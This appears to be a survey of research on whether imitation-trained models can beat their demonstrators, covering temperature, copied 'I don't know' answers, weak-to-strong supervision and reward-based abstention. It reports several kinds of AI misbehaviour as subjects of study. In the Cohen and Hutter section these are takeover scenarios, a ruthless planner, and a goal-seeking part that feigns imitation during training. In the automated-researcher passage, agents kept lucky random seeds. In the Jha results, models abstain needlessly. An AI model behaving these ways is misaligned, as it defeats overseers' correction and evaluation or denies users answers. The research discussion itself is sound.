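Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use that word for a learner that performs better than the best of its demonstrators. Suppose there are $k$ demonstrators, and $f_i(y\mid x)$ is the probability that demonstrator $i$ gives reply $y$ in situation $x$. Each reply earns a reward, such as the chance of winning after a chess move, and $R(f)$ is the average reward of someone who behaves like $f$. A learner $\hat f$ transcends its demonstrators if

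$$R(\hat f) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

Their first result is the theorem that a plain copy never does this. They assume that each record comes from a demonstrator picked at random, with the same chance for everyone in every situation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough learner, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the learner matches the average of all the demonstrators. The reward for averaged behaviour is the average of the rewards, so

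$$R(\hat f)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}R(f_i)\le \max_i R(f_i)$$

For example, if three players solve 50%, 40% and 30% of a set of chess puzzles, a plain copy of all three solves 40%, which is better than the weakest player but worse than the strongest.

The copy can do better if it stops choosing replies in the same proportions as its demonstrators. A setting called temperature controls this. At temperature 1, a model picks each reply with the probability it learned. At a lower temperature $\tau$, it favours the likelier replies. The usual formula is

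$$\hat f_\tau(y\mid x)=\frac{\hat f(y\mid x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}\hat f(y'\mid x)^{1/\tau}}$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the model always gives the single likeliest reply. (The proofs in *Transcendence* use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

Suppose two chess players each find the best move in some position 40% of the time and otherwise play a favourite blunder, which is different for each player. A plain copy of the two plays the best move 40% of the time and each blunder 30% of the time, so it is exactly as good as they are. At a temperature of 0.5 it plays the best move 47% of the time, at 0.1 it plays it 90% of the time, and near zero it always plays it. This amounts to a plurality vote, in which the move with the most support wins even if it has less than half of the total.

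Zhang and colleagues prove that if always giving the most likely reply beats the best demonstrator, then so does sampling at any temperature below some threshold. They give two situations in which this happens. In the first, a single demonstrator plays perfectly except for a fixed share of moves chosen at random. The perfect move is still the most likely, so a low temperature removes the noise, much as pruning did for the pilots. In the second, each demonstrator is perfect on one part of the subject and picks at random elsewhere. With ten such specialists and 30 possible moves, the right move gets a probability of 0.13 and each wrong move gets 0.03. At low temperature the copy is right on every part of the subject, although nine of the ten demonstrators pick at random on any given part.

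To test the theory, the team trained three small language models on written records of chess games from Lichess, a website where people played about a billion games between January and October 2023. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game, not the rules, the board or the players' ratings. The models learned from games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, respectively. Each model then played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

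At a temperature of 0.001, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though Zhang and colleagues elsewhere give a figure of about 1450 for the model with a limit of 1000. A rating of 1500 is 500 points above the best player in that model's data, and on a standard rating scale, a player with that lead should take roughly 95% of the points. The two models surpassed their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model with a limit of 1500 did not surpass its data at any temperature.

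The improvement came mostly from a small number of positions. Across 100 games by the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised its average chance of winning from 37.8% to 40.0%, and it chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. In some positions, its chance of winning rose by more than five percentage points. This fits the fact that weak players often lose by playing reasonably and then making one terrible move. Different players tend to make different terrible moves, so the vote removes them.

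Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players are too much alike. They measured how varied people's moves were in common positions, and found the least variety in the data with a limit of 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 might be like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 isn't like one rated 2000 who makes random errors. Their evidence is thin because it comes from three datasets and leaves out most of the middle game, where nearly every position is unique. The results would look the same if small models that play without a board cannot get much beyond 1500, whatever their data. The team did find support for the role of variety in a simpler test, in which five artificial demonstrators labelled points using distorted versions of a correct rule. The learner surpassed all five when their distortions were large and its temperature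 was low.

Most chess positions are unique, so the models could not simply pick the move that most players had made in each one. They had to generalize from similar positions, as the decision trees did from similar moments in a flight. A low temperature also cannot undo every effect of copying weak players, since a chess model may lower its play to match the skill level it infers from the moves so far. Zhang and colleagues say they have shown that a model can remove errors, but have no evidence that it can find solutions that human experts could not.

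### Specialists write about what they know

The theorem against plain copying assumes that everyone is equally likely to have written about everything. In reality, lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, drop the assumption, and show that a copy can then beat its demonstrators without any change of temperature. For two demonstrators $a$ and $b$, it can do so only if

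$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big]>0$$

where $r_x(a)$ is how well $a$ does on question $x$, and $g(a\mid x)$ is the chance that $a$ wrote the training example for a question like $x$. In words, whoever is better at a question must also be likelier to have answered it.

Suppose a lawyer gets 90% of legal questions right and 10% of cryptography questions, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On a test split evenly between the two subjects, each scores 50%. A plain copy trained on both people's answers to every question would also score 50%. But if the lawyer supplies nine in ten of the legal examples and the cryptographer supplies nine in ten of the cryptography examples, the copy scores 82%.

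Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. They distinguish it from *skill denoising*, in which a vote removes scattered errors, and *skill generalisation*, in which a model combines facts from different people to answer a question that none of them could. To study all three, they invented a world of people, places and organisations that the models could not have learned about in pretraining. Simulated demonstrators, each with some true and some false beliefs about this world, wrote short paragraphs, and the team fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on them.

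In the denoising setup, every demonstrator was right about the same share of facts, and their false beliefs were independent. With 100 demonstrators who were each right about 20% of the facts, the model got more than 80% right at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to theirs. The improvement at temperature zero depends heavily on the errors being independent, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions.

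Selection still works when people share misconceptions, provided they mostly write about subjects they understand. Each demonstrator in this experiment knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. The experiment varied how closely they kept to those areas when they wrote. With enough demonstrators who mostly wrote about what they knew, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it fell as they wrote more about things they didn't know.

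Generalisation was much harder. Suppose one person knows that Mira works at a certain mill, and another knows which town the mill is in. A model trained on what both people say should be able to name the town where Mira works. Abreu and colleagues tested this with a larger model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained it on the single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step questions that one demonstrator could answer alone. On questions that needed two demonstrators' knowledge, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a crude guessing rule. Rewording the single facts in more varied ways raised this to 37%, and letting the model write out the intermediate step raised it to over 60%. The model could recall nearly all the single facts, so most of its wrong answers were to questions where it could recall both facts it needed.

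Skill selection probably explains much of why pretraining produces models that know more than any one person. People who don't know when the Suez Canal opened rarely write a web page to say so, so the web mostly records what people know or think they know. In fine-tuning, however, a developer may give a writer a question and ask for a reply. A writer who doesn't know the answer still has to say something, so "I don't know" enters the training data from someone who would not have written about the subject on the web.

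### A vote removes scattered errors, but it keeps a shared "I don't know"

The demonstrators in these experiments always made a move or stated a fact rather than abstaining. The experiments therefore don't show how a vote would handle abstentions, but the theory implies a discouraging result.

Suppose that 100 people say when the Suez Canal opened, and that 40 of them know it was 1869. The other 60 might guess, and settle on 20 different wrong years with three people each. They might all have read the same misprinted guidebook and give the same wrong year. Or they might all say "I don't know". A model that copies the whole group perfectly would reply as follows:

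| The other 60 people | Model's replies at temperature 1 | Model's reply near temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| guess 20 different years | 1869 (40%), various wrong years (60%) | 1869 |
| repeat one wrong year | 1869 (40%), the misprinted year (60%) | the misprinted year |
| say "I don't know" | 1869 (40%), "I don't know" (60%) | "I don't know" |

The same number of people know the answer in each row. When the rest guess, the vote succeeds because their guesses are spread over many wrong years, none of which gets more than 3% of the votes. When the rest admit that they don't know, they all give essentially the same answer, so their votes combine as they do when people share a misconception. The model therefore does worse with honest demonstrators than with careless ones who guess.

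Lowering the temperature helps the model give the right answer when the other answers are scattered guesses, but here it removes the right answer. At temperature 1, a user who asked ten times would almost certainly see "1869" at least once, but near zero the user would never see it. At that setting, the model gives an answer people know only if more of them give it than abstain. A small group who know the answer will therefore prevail over a large crowd of guessers, but not over a slightly larger group of abstainers.

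Differences in wording split the vote for abstaining only a little. A language model generates one token at a time, and "I don't know", "I'm not sure" and "I have no idea" all begin with "I", so they still count together at the first word. A better remedy would be to leave out the abstentions and count only the answers, which are all right in the third row of the table. Someone has to decide to do this, because neither the loss nor the temperature excludes abstentions.

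This holds for a model that matches the proportions in its data. A fine-tuned model that can tell whether it knows the date might learn to abstain only when it doesn't. The earlier arguments about the three possible rules allow for this, but the vote alone does not make it more likely.

### What it costs to learn from a demonstrator who makes mistakes

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study how much data a learner needs in order to do as well as its demonstrator would without the mistakes. They write the flawed demonstrator as

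$$\pi^{*}_{\eta}=(1-\eta)\,\pi^{*}+\eta\,\nu$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the demonstrator at their best, $\eta$ is the share of steps that go wrong, and $\nu$ describes what happens on those steps.

If the learner has only recorded demonstrations, the number it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task once the error rate exceeds about one mistake per attempt, because error-free attempts become rare. In one test, the task is to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7. With 20% of the steps corrupted, only about one recorded attempt in a thousand would be free of errors. The *Transcendence* result about a single noisy demonstrator avoids this difficulty by assuming unlimited data.

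The learner does much better if it can make its own attempts and ask the flawed demonstrator what to do next at each step, a method known as on-policy distillation. It then gets advice about the situations it will face, and the data it needs grows much more slowly with the length of the task. Sriraman and colleagues found the predicted advantage both on the addition task and on school mathematics problems, where they made the teacher model unreliable by raising its temperature to 4. Human demonstrators can rarely comment on every step a model takes, so the method suits teachers that are themselves models.

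Their guarantee also has a condition that bears on copied ignorance. When the learner doesn't know how often the demonstrator errs, the data it needs grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\left(1-\eta(1+\rho)\right)^{2}}$$

where $\rho$ is the largest probability that the noise gives to any one action. The guarantee fails once $\eta(1+\rho)$ reaches 1, which is the point at which the commonest error becomes as frequent as the right action. With the Suez Canal, $\eta$ is 0.6 in every row of the table. If the 60 people guess 20 different years, $\rho$ is 0.05 and the product is 0.63, so learning is possible. If they all abstain, $\rho$ is 1 and the product is 1.2. A learner that sees only these replies cannot tell a group in which most people are ignorant from one in which "I don't know" is the right thing to say.

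### Strong models that learn from weak ones

Even without a crowd to learn from, a model might surpass its demonstrator if it already knows the subject from pretraining. It might treat poor fine-tuning examples as a hint about which task to do, then do it with its own knowledge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The team included Gao, whose earlier argument implies that a perfect copy would gain nothing.

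They first fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with good training. From the three scores they calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

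If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on correct labels scores 90%, and the strong model trained on weak labels scores 75%, the PGR is 0.5. A perfect copy of the weak model would have a PGR of 0.

The strong models almost always beat the weak ones, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, the strong model could recover more than 40% of the gap when the two models were close in size, but recovered almost none when the weak model was very small. When predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, it usually recovered about 10%.

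The strong models copied some of their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues found that a strong model's rate of agreement with its weak supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If the weak model is right 70% of the time and the strong one agrees with it 80% of the time, the strong model must have copied an error on at least 10% of the questions. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell, before the strong model had seen all its examples once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. The strong models surpassed their supervisors because training stopped before they had fully learned to copy them. With unlimited data, the team expected perfect imitation and no gain.

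Larger models copied fewer errors, which surprised the team, since a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. They tentatively suggest that the errors of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit from limited data. Adding a loss term that reinforced the strong model's own confident predictions, even where the labels contradicted them, reduced the copying further. With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this raised the typical PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It didn't help in every setting, and sometimes hurt performance when the models were close in size.

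These results are better evidence about mistakes than about ignorance, because the language tasks required one of two labels, so the weak model could be wrong but could not abstain. Burns and colleagues also warn that their strong models may have had no ready-made way to represent a smaller model's errors, while future models will probably represent human behaviour very well. In their initial experiments, strong models gained less when the supervisor's errors were easier to imitate. Language models are trained on many examples of people saying they don't know something, so a human "I don't know" may be among the easiest patterns to copy, particularly when it is associated with certain topics.

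Later theory supports the advice to stop early. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) recommends against training the strong model for too long, and derives limits on its performance that depend mainly on the weak model's accuracy and calibration and on the training objective. For tasks where the answer is a number, it proves that under certain assumptions the strong model beats the weak one by at least the amount by which the two disagree. A strong model that copies the weak one perfectly therefore has no guaranteed gain.

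In 2026, Wen, Liu and colleagues returned to the problem in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using two small open models, of half a billion and four billion parameters, to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* puts the cost at about $18,000.

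Several of the agents' best methods used the strong model's knowledge to decide which weak labels to trust. One method, with a PGR of 0.93, searched the strong model's internal states for a pattern that might separate true from false. It gave most weight to examples where that pattern agreed with the weak label, and much less to the rest. A method like this does not train the learner to match its demonstrator, so its success is little evidence of what ordinary fine-tuning would do. But it does show that weak labels need not limit a strong model to the weak model's level.

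It is less clear how widely this works. The agents could check their scores as often as they liked, and some tried different random seeds and kept those that happened to score well. Wen and colleagues tested two of the methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's untrained guesses were much poorer. The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's normal training system. That method had earlier reached a PGR of 0.78, but here the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The base model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, though Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of eliciting them, such as letting the model reason before it chose, would have drawn out more of its knowledge.

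## The case for keeping the limit and the case for training past it

A strong model can outperform its weak teachers if developers design its training to draw on what it already knows. Some researchers would rather keep models limited to what people can do, because a system with that limit is unlikely to do anything much worse than people do. Others want the model to work out what its demonstrators were trying to achieve, then use its own knowledge to pursue it. The leading AI companies have mostly taken a third approach, rewarding the model for results after it has learned by imitation.

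### A copy of a person should be about as dangerous as a person

Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an AI system that took control of all humanity and let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, because no one has ever taken such control and very few people would let humanity die out if they did. Training that works better makes the model harder to tell from a person, and should therefore make it safer. They want regulators to restrict systems that developers train to be as competent as possible over long periods, without putting the same burden on imitators.

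One objection is that nobody has ever been able to take control of humanity, so history is weak evidence of what people would do if they could. It's easy to think of some who might have tried. One reply is that, under the capability cap, a copy of an ordinary person wouldn't get the chance either, because it has roughly that person's powers. But then much of the safety comes from the copy's weakness rather than its human motives, and it lasts only as long as the cap does. Even with the cap, a million copies working day and night would have powers that no single person has.

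Cohen and Hutter rely on the limit when they discuss fiction. Suppose a model predicts that it is writing a story in which an AI takes over the world. They argue that the human author of such a story wouldn't know how to take over the world, so a model that copies the author would write a plot and not a working plan. Copied ignorance is useful here because the model might know enough to improve on the author's plan, but would leave that knowledge out if it copied the author faithfully.

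Another objection, from *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019), is that human decisions come from planning, so a model trained to imitate them well should end up containing a planner. As Cohen and Hutter restate the worry, "achieve this as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this as a person would". A planner following the simpler rule might seize every resource it could to ensure success.

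Cohen and Hutter reply that nobody in the training data ever planned that ruthlessly. Agonising for hours over the wording of a paper is easy to distinguish from taking over the world to guarantee the wording. A model that used a human planner for most tasks and a ruthless one for a few would also be a needlessly complicated explanation of the data. Yudkowsky argued that any model able to simulate a person's planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan does nothing until something carries it out, and that the imitator needs its planner only to predict what people do.

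A more elaborate scenario comes from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mainly about reinforcement learning. A goal-seeking part of the network imitates people during training so that training won't change it, then pursues its own aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part's only useful job during training would be to approve the output of whatever part does the imitating. Because that job is trivial, they argue, training would tend to put those weights to better use. They are less confident in this reply than in their others because it depends on the design of future networks.

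### An imitator that asks for help

Even a good imitator makes mistakes while learning, and one mistake can put it in a situation the demonstrator never faced. Earlier guarantees covered only tasks that restart, such as driving with a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a learner with guarantees for tasks that never restart.

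The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. As it watches the demonstrator act, it raises the weight of models that predicted the actions well. At each step it consults only the leading models. For every possible action, it takes the *lowest* probability that any of them gives, and it uses whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator:

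$$\pi^{i}(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi'\in\Pi^{\alpha}}\pi'(a\mid h),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a \pi^{i}(a\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $\Pi^{\alpha}$ is the set of leading models, and $\theta$ is the chance of asking. A smaller $\alpha$ adds more models to the set. Suppose one leading model gives the demonstrator a 0.7 probability of turning left and 0.3 of turning right, and another gives 0.4 and 0.6. The learner turns left with probability 0.4, turns right with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining probability of 0.3. When the leading models agree, it doesn't ask.

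If the learner gave the true model of the demonstrator a prior weight of $w$, that model stays in the leading set forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, which is at least 99% if $\alpha$ is a hundredth of $w$. The learner also asks the demonstrator less and less often. As long as the true model stays in the set, events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge are also unlikely with the learner in charge.

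This last guarantee is the one that matters for safety, but the proven bound is very loose. A generous case would have two possible actions, $w$ at one half and $\alpha$ at 0.05. Even for the learner's first step in that case, the formula gives a probability below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause less than about once in $10^{43}$ tries. The guarantee shows that a safe imitator of this kind exists in principle, but it is of little use for calculating how safe a real one would be.

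The learner did much better in a toy simulation. It took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients, each of whom leaves if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. It had about half a million models of the agent to choose from. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client ever left. The learner asked for help about 487 times per run, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests.

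Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the true demonstrator must be on the learner's list, which they say is infeasible in many real settings. They have no general advice on how to estimate $w$, which someone must do to choose $\alpha$. The demonstrator also has to remain available to answer questions.

None of this would reduce copied ignorance, because the learner asks when it can't predict what the demonstrator would do, not when it can't answer the question. If all its leading models assign a 98% probability to the demonstrator saying "I don't know" when shown a Portuguese medicine label, the learner will say "I don't know" 98% of the time without asking.

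### What a pure imitator would give up

A model trained to imitate people may not copy their ability to keep learning. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes (2026) imagines training a network similar to a language model on the record of a program that teaches itself a video game, from random play through a million rounds of improvement. The program improved by changing its own weights. The network's weights are fixed after training, so it would have to reproduce millions of weight changes using only its temporary internal activity. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, and says the same of imitating how people learn. A model might imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying a branch of mathematics, but not the process that changed him, at least not well enough to imitate years spent building a new field.

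If that is right, a pure imitator could match the demonstrators only over short stretches of work, and would fall behind them over years.

A reader replied that a model can write notes to itself and read them later, so it needn't do all its learning in one step. Byrnes answered by imagining a model that is given a linear algebra textbook but has never seen the subject before. Every sentence explains one unfamiliar idea in terms of others, and the model reads the book with the same fixed weights each time it produces a word. Byrnes argued that the model would find its own notes as unintelligible as the book. The reader thought that a capable model could learn to write explanations suited to itself, perhaps with help from reinforcement learning. Nobody had run the experiment, and Byrnes's argument on this point is more an intuition than a proof.

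Developers could avoid the problem with a separate algorithm that keeps updating the weights. But the system would then be learning from something other than human examples, so Cohen and Hutter's argument would no longer apply. Anyone who wants the safety of pure imitation has to accept a system that may never do original work that takes years.

### Doing what the person was trying to do

Suppose Ana wants noodles and walks to a noodle bar on Station Road that closed last week. A robot sent to fetch the same kind of lunch knows that the bar has closed and that another one, on Mill Lane, is open. If the robot clones Ana's behaviour, it will still walk to Station Road. If it works out what she wanted, it will go to Mill Lane and do better than she did.

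To work this out, it has to consider her aims and her beliefs together:

$$P(\text{aim},\text{beliefs}\mid\text{actions})\propto P(\text{actions}\mid\text{aim},\text{beliefs})\,P(\text{aim},\text{beliefs})$$

Say that the robot starts out thinking Ana is equally likely to want noodles or curry, and that there is an 80% chance she hasn't heard about the closure. If she wants noodles and thinks the shop is open, she will walk there with probability 0.9. In every other case the probability is 0.05. After seeing her set off for Station Road, the robot calculates

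$$P(\text{noodles}\mid\text{walk})=\frac{0.5\,(0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.05)}{0.5\,(0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.05)+0.5\times0.05}\approx 0.94$$

If the robot had assumed that Ana knew everything it knew, the walk would have been equally unlikely whatever she wanted, and its estimate would have stayed at 0.5. A learner that knows more than its demonstrator must allow for that person's ignorance, or it will misread what they want.

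*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that makes inferences like this one. In one example, a simulated person takes a roundabout route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian cafe. The person might be avoiding a tempting doughnut shop on the shorter route, or might have wanted noodles and not known that the noodle shop was closed. The program inferred a strong liking for noodles only when it also assumed that the person thought the noodle shop was open. Forty people wrote their own explanations of the route, and the three they gave most often were the three that the program ranked highest.

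The program could also infer that someone preferred the option they chose less often. When a person bought doughnuts twice and went to the vegetarian cafe once, it gave a 59% probability that the person liked the cafe better, because temptation could explain the doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same choices, 54% agreed, a narrow majority that supports the program's uncertainty more than its conclusion.

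In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used the idea to help real people. Twelve volunteers played a computer game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often, and played as if they underestimated gravity. The program searched for a version of the game's physics in which their button presses would have made sense, and found one where everything happened more slowly. It then calculated where each new press would have taken the craft under those physics, and chose the real control that would take it there. Players landed successfully far more often with this help. Asked on a seven-point scale whether the game carried out their intended actions, they gave an average of 5.25 with the help and 2.75 without it.

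This approach gives an attractive result for copied ignorance. A shop assistant who can't read Portuguese tells a customer "I don't know what this label says". The assistant presumably aims to tell customers what labels say, and to be honest when they can't read one. A learner that shares this aim and reads Portuguese will translate the label, even though no demonstrator did.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann raised the main objection in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017). They proved that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make in pursuing it. Ana might want noodles and be misinformed. She might be perfectly informed and enjoy walking up to locked doors. Or she might hate locked doors and irrationally always do the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same walk. Watching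 her for longer doesn't help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever she does next. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably help either, since the absurd ones can be as simple as the sensible one.

The usual reply is to add assumptions. Reddy and colleagues had to know the players' aims in the training games before they could infer the players' beliefs. They found that learning aims and beliefs together was usually too difficult. Even with known aims, a player's behavior on a single task could be explained by a belief that every button led straight to the target, so they used nine landing sites. Evans and colleagues gave their program a limited set of possible biases and false beliefs.

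Less is needed in some special cases. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers how people making yes-or-no decisions without full information weigh one kind of mistake against the other. An observer can sometimes identify this trade-off exactly, even if the people decide badly, and greater uncertainty makes it easier to identify. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the setting rules out most of the strange explanations. We make such assumptions without noticing in the shop assistant's case, but a developer would have to put them into the training, and a mistake there could lead the learner to "correct" something the person really meant.

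### Paying for right answers

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, want AI systems to rely much less on human examples. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that copying people can produce competence in many fields but not new knowledge, because undiscovered theorems and technologies aren't in the data. They also worry that systems will copy human mistakes. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and only contact with the world could have corrected it. They want systems to learn over long periods from the measured consequences of their own actions, such as exam results or a user's heart rate.

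Silver and Sutton give AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for mathematics, as one example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated some 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton accept that people have fewer chances to step in when systems act for long periods. They suggest that a system could notice when people are unhappy with it, and that people could gradually correct its rewards.

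Rewards deal with "I don't know" in a way that imitation can't. Take the scoring scheme that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, but let a wrong answer lose $c$ points. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p-c(1-p)$ points from answering, so it should answer when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

Whatever its demonstrators knew, the learner should answer when it is more than 50% sure if the penalty for a wrong answer is $c=1$, and when it is more than 75% sure if $c=3$. If it is 90% sure but says "I don't know" because its demonstrators did, it loses an average of 0.8 points when $c=1$ and 0.6 when $c=3$. In the earlier example of 100 questions, where a perfect copy falsely denied knowing 40 answers, it would lose 32 or 24 points at that level of confidence. The loss reaches zero only when the penalty is nine points, as in Kalai and colleagues'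 example.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models this way on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and $r$ for abstaining, and they varied $r$. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when $p$, the probability of being right, is above $(1+r)/2$.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Granite (2 billion parameters): right / wrong / abstained | Qwen (4 billion parameters): right / wrong / abstained |
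|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7.0% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% / 6.0% / 78.0% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41.0% |

Most of these results can be predicted from the rewards. The questions had four possible answers, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, guessing was no worse than abstaining, and neither model ever abstained. When it was 0.3, Qwen's right answers fell by about 20 percentage points and its wrong answers by 22, compared with the model before training. So it would have correctly answered a little under half of the questions it newly abstained on, well below the 65% at which the expected reward for answering matches the reward for abstaining.

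Granite abstained too often. When abstaining earned a reward of 0, it still answered about a fifth of the questions and got 71% of those right. When the reward was 0.3, it abstained on everything, and it would have earned slightly more by still answering that fifth. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little. But rewards can evidently produce needless abstention even without an ignorant demonstrator to copy.

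### Reinforcement learning needs something to reward

Jha and colleagues had less success with open-ended mathematics. Before reinforcement learning, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of the problems. Training raised its share of right answers from about 50% to 66%, but Granite never learned to abstain. The method draws eight replies to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. At that initial rate, only about one group in 400 would include an abstention, so the method had almost no abstentions to reinforce.

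As Goldberg had suggested, Jha and colleagues then had the model imitate some abstentions before reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on medical questions with 30% of the answers replaced at random by "I don't know", which amounts to copying a demonstrator whose ignorance follows no pattern. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model was right on 35% of problems, wrong on 26%, and abstained on 39%. They present this as a good tradeoff because it halved the original model's errors. It looks like a bad one compared with the model that had only reinforcement learning, because the share of wrong answers was eight points lower but the share of right answers was 31 points lower. The model also still abstained often, even though reinforcement learning had penalised abstention.

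The same difficulty affects a model that has copied too much ignorance. If 98% of its replies are "I don't know", a group of eight replies has only a 15% chance of containing a real answer. Reinforcement learning can still make progress, though slowly. If every reply is "I don't know", it can't, because there are no real answers to reward.

Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, studied this problem in robots. A clone trained on a few demonstrations may give no probability at all to actions that the demonstrator would sometimes have taken. They proved that in some tasks, with too few demonstrations, this happens at least half the time and rules out near-optimal behaviour. Reinforcement learning that relies on the clone's own attempts then can't fix it. Their test of a good starting point is that for some $\gamma$ above zero,

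$$\pi(a\mid s)\ge\gamma\,\pi_{\text{demonstrator}}(a\mid s)$$

for every action in every situation. The smaller $\gamma$ is, the more attempts the learner needs.

One recommendation is to train the model to reflect its uncertainty about the demonstrator. If the model has seen the demonstrator choose between left and right only once, and the demonstrator went left, an ordinary clone always goes left. A learner that began by treating every possible demonstrator as equally likely should go left two-thirds of the time, and should reach 99% only after about 100 such records. Training this way made later reinforcement learning work considerably better on simulated and real robots, without making the robots worse at the start. It wouldn't help if thousands of examples showed the demonstrator answering "I don't know", because the model would have no doubt about what the demonstrator does.

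Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning ever adds ability or only makes a model more likely to do what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better when each model had one try per problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had many tries. This suggests that the training made the models more likely to produce some solutions they already had, and made them lose others. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many tries it had.

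Both findings could be right, since short training on familiar problems is less likely to produce new abilities. The dispute matters less for copied ignorance than for the limit on ability. A model that knows the answer but says "I don't know" doesn't need a new ability, so reinforcement learning could help it even if the pessimistic account is right.

AI systems have since clearly gone beyond their demonstrators in mathematics. As the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's AI disproved a hypothesis that many other results had depended on, about how hard logic problems are to solve. In Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. A month later, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the work needed to multiply two large $n$-by-$n$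 matrices grows as $n^{9/4}$. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), and an AI that faithfully copied them would have expected the same.

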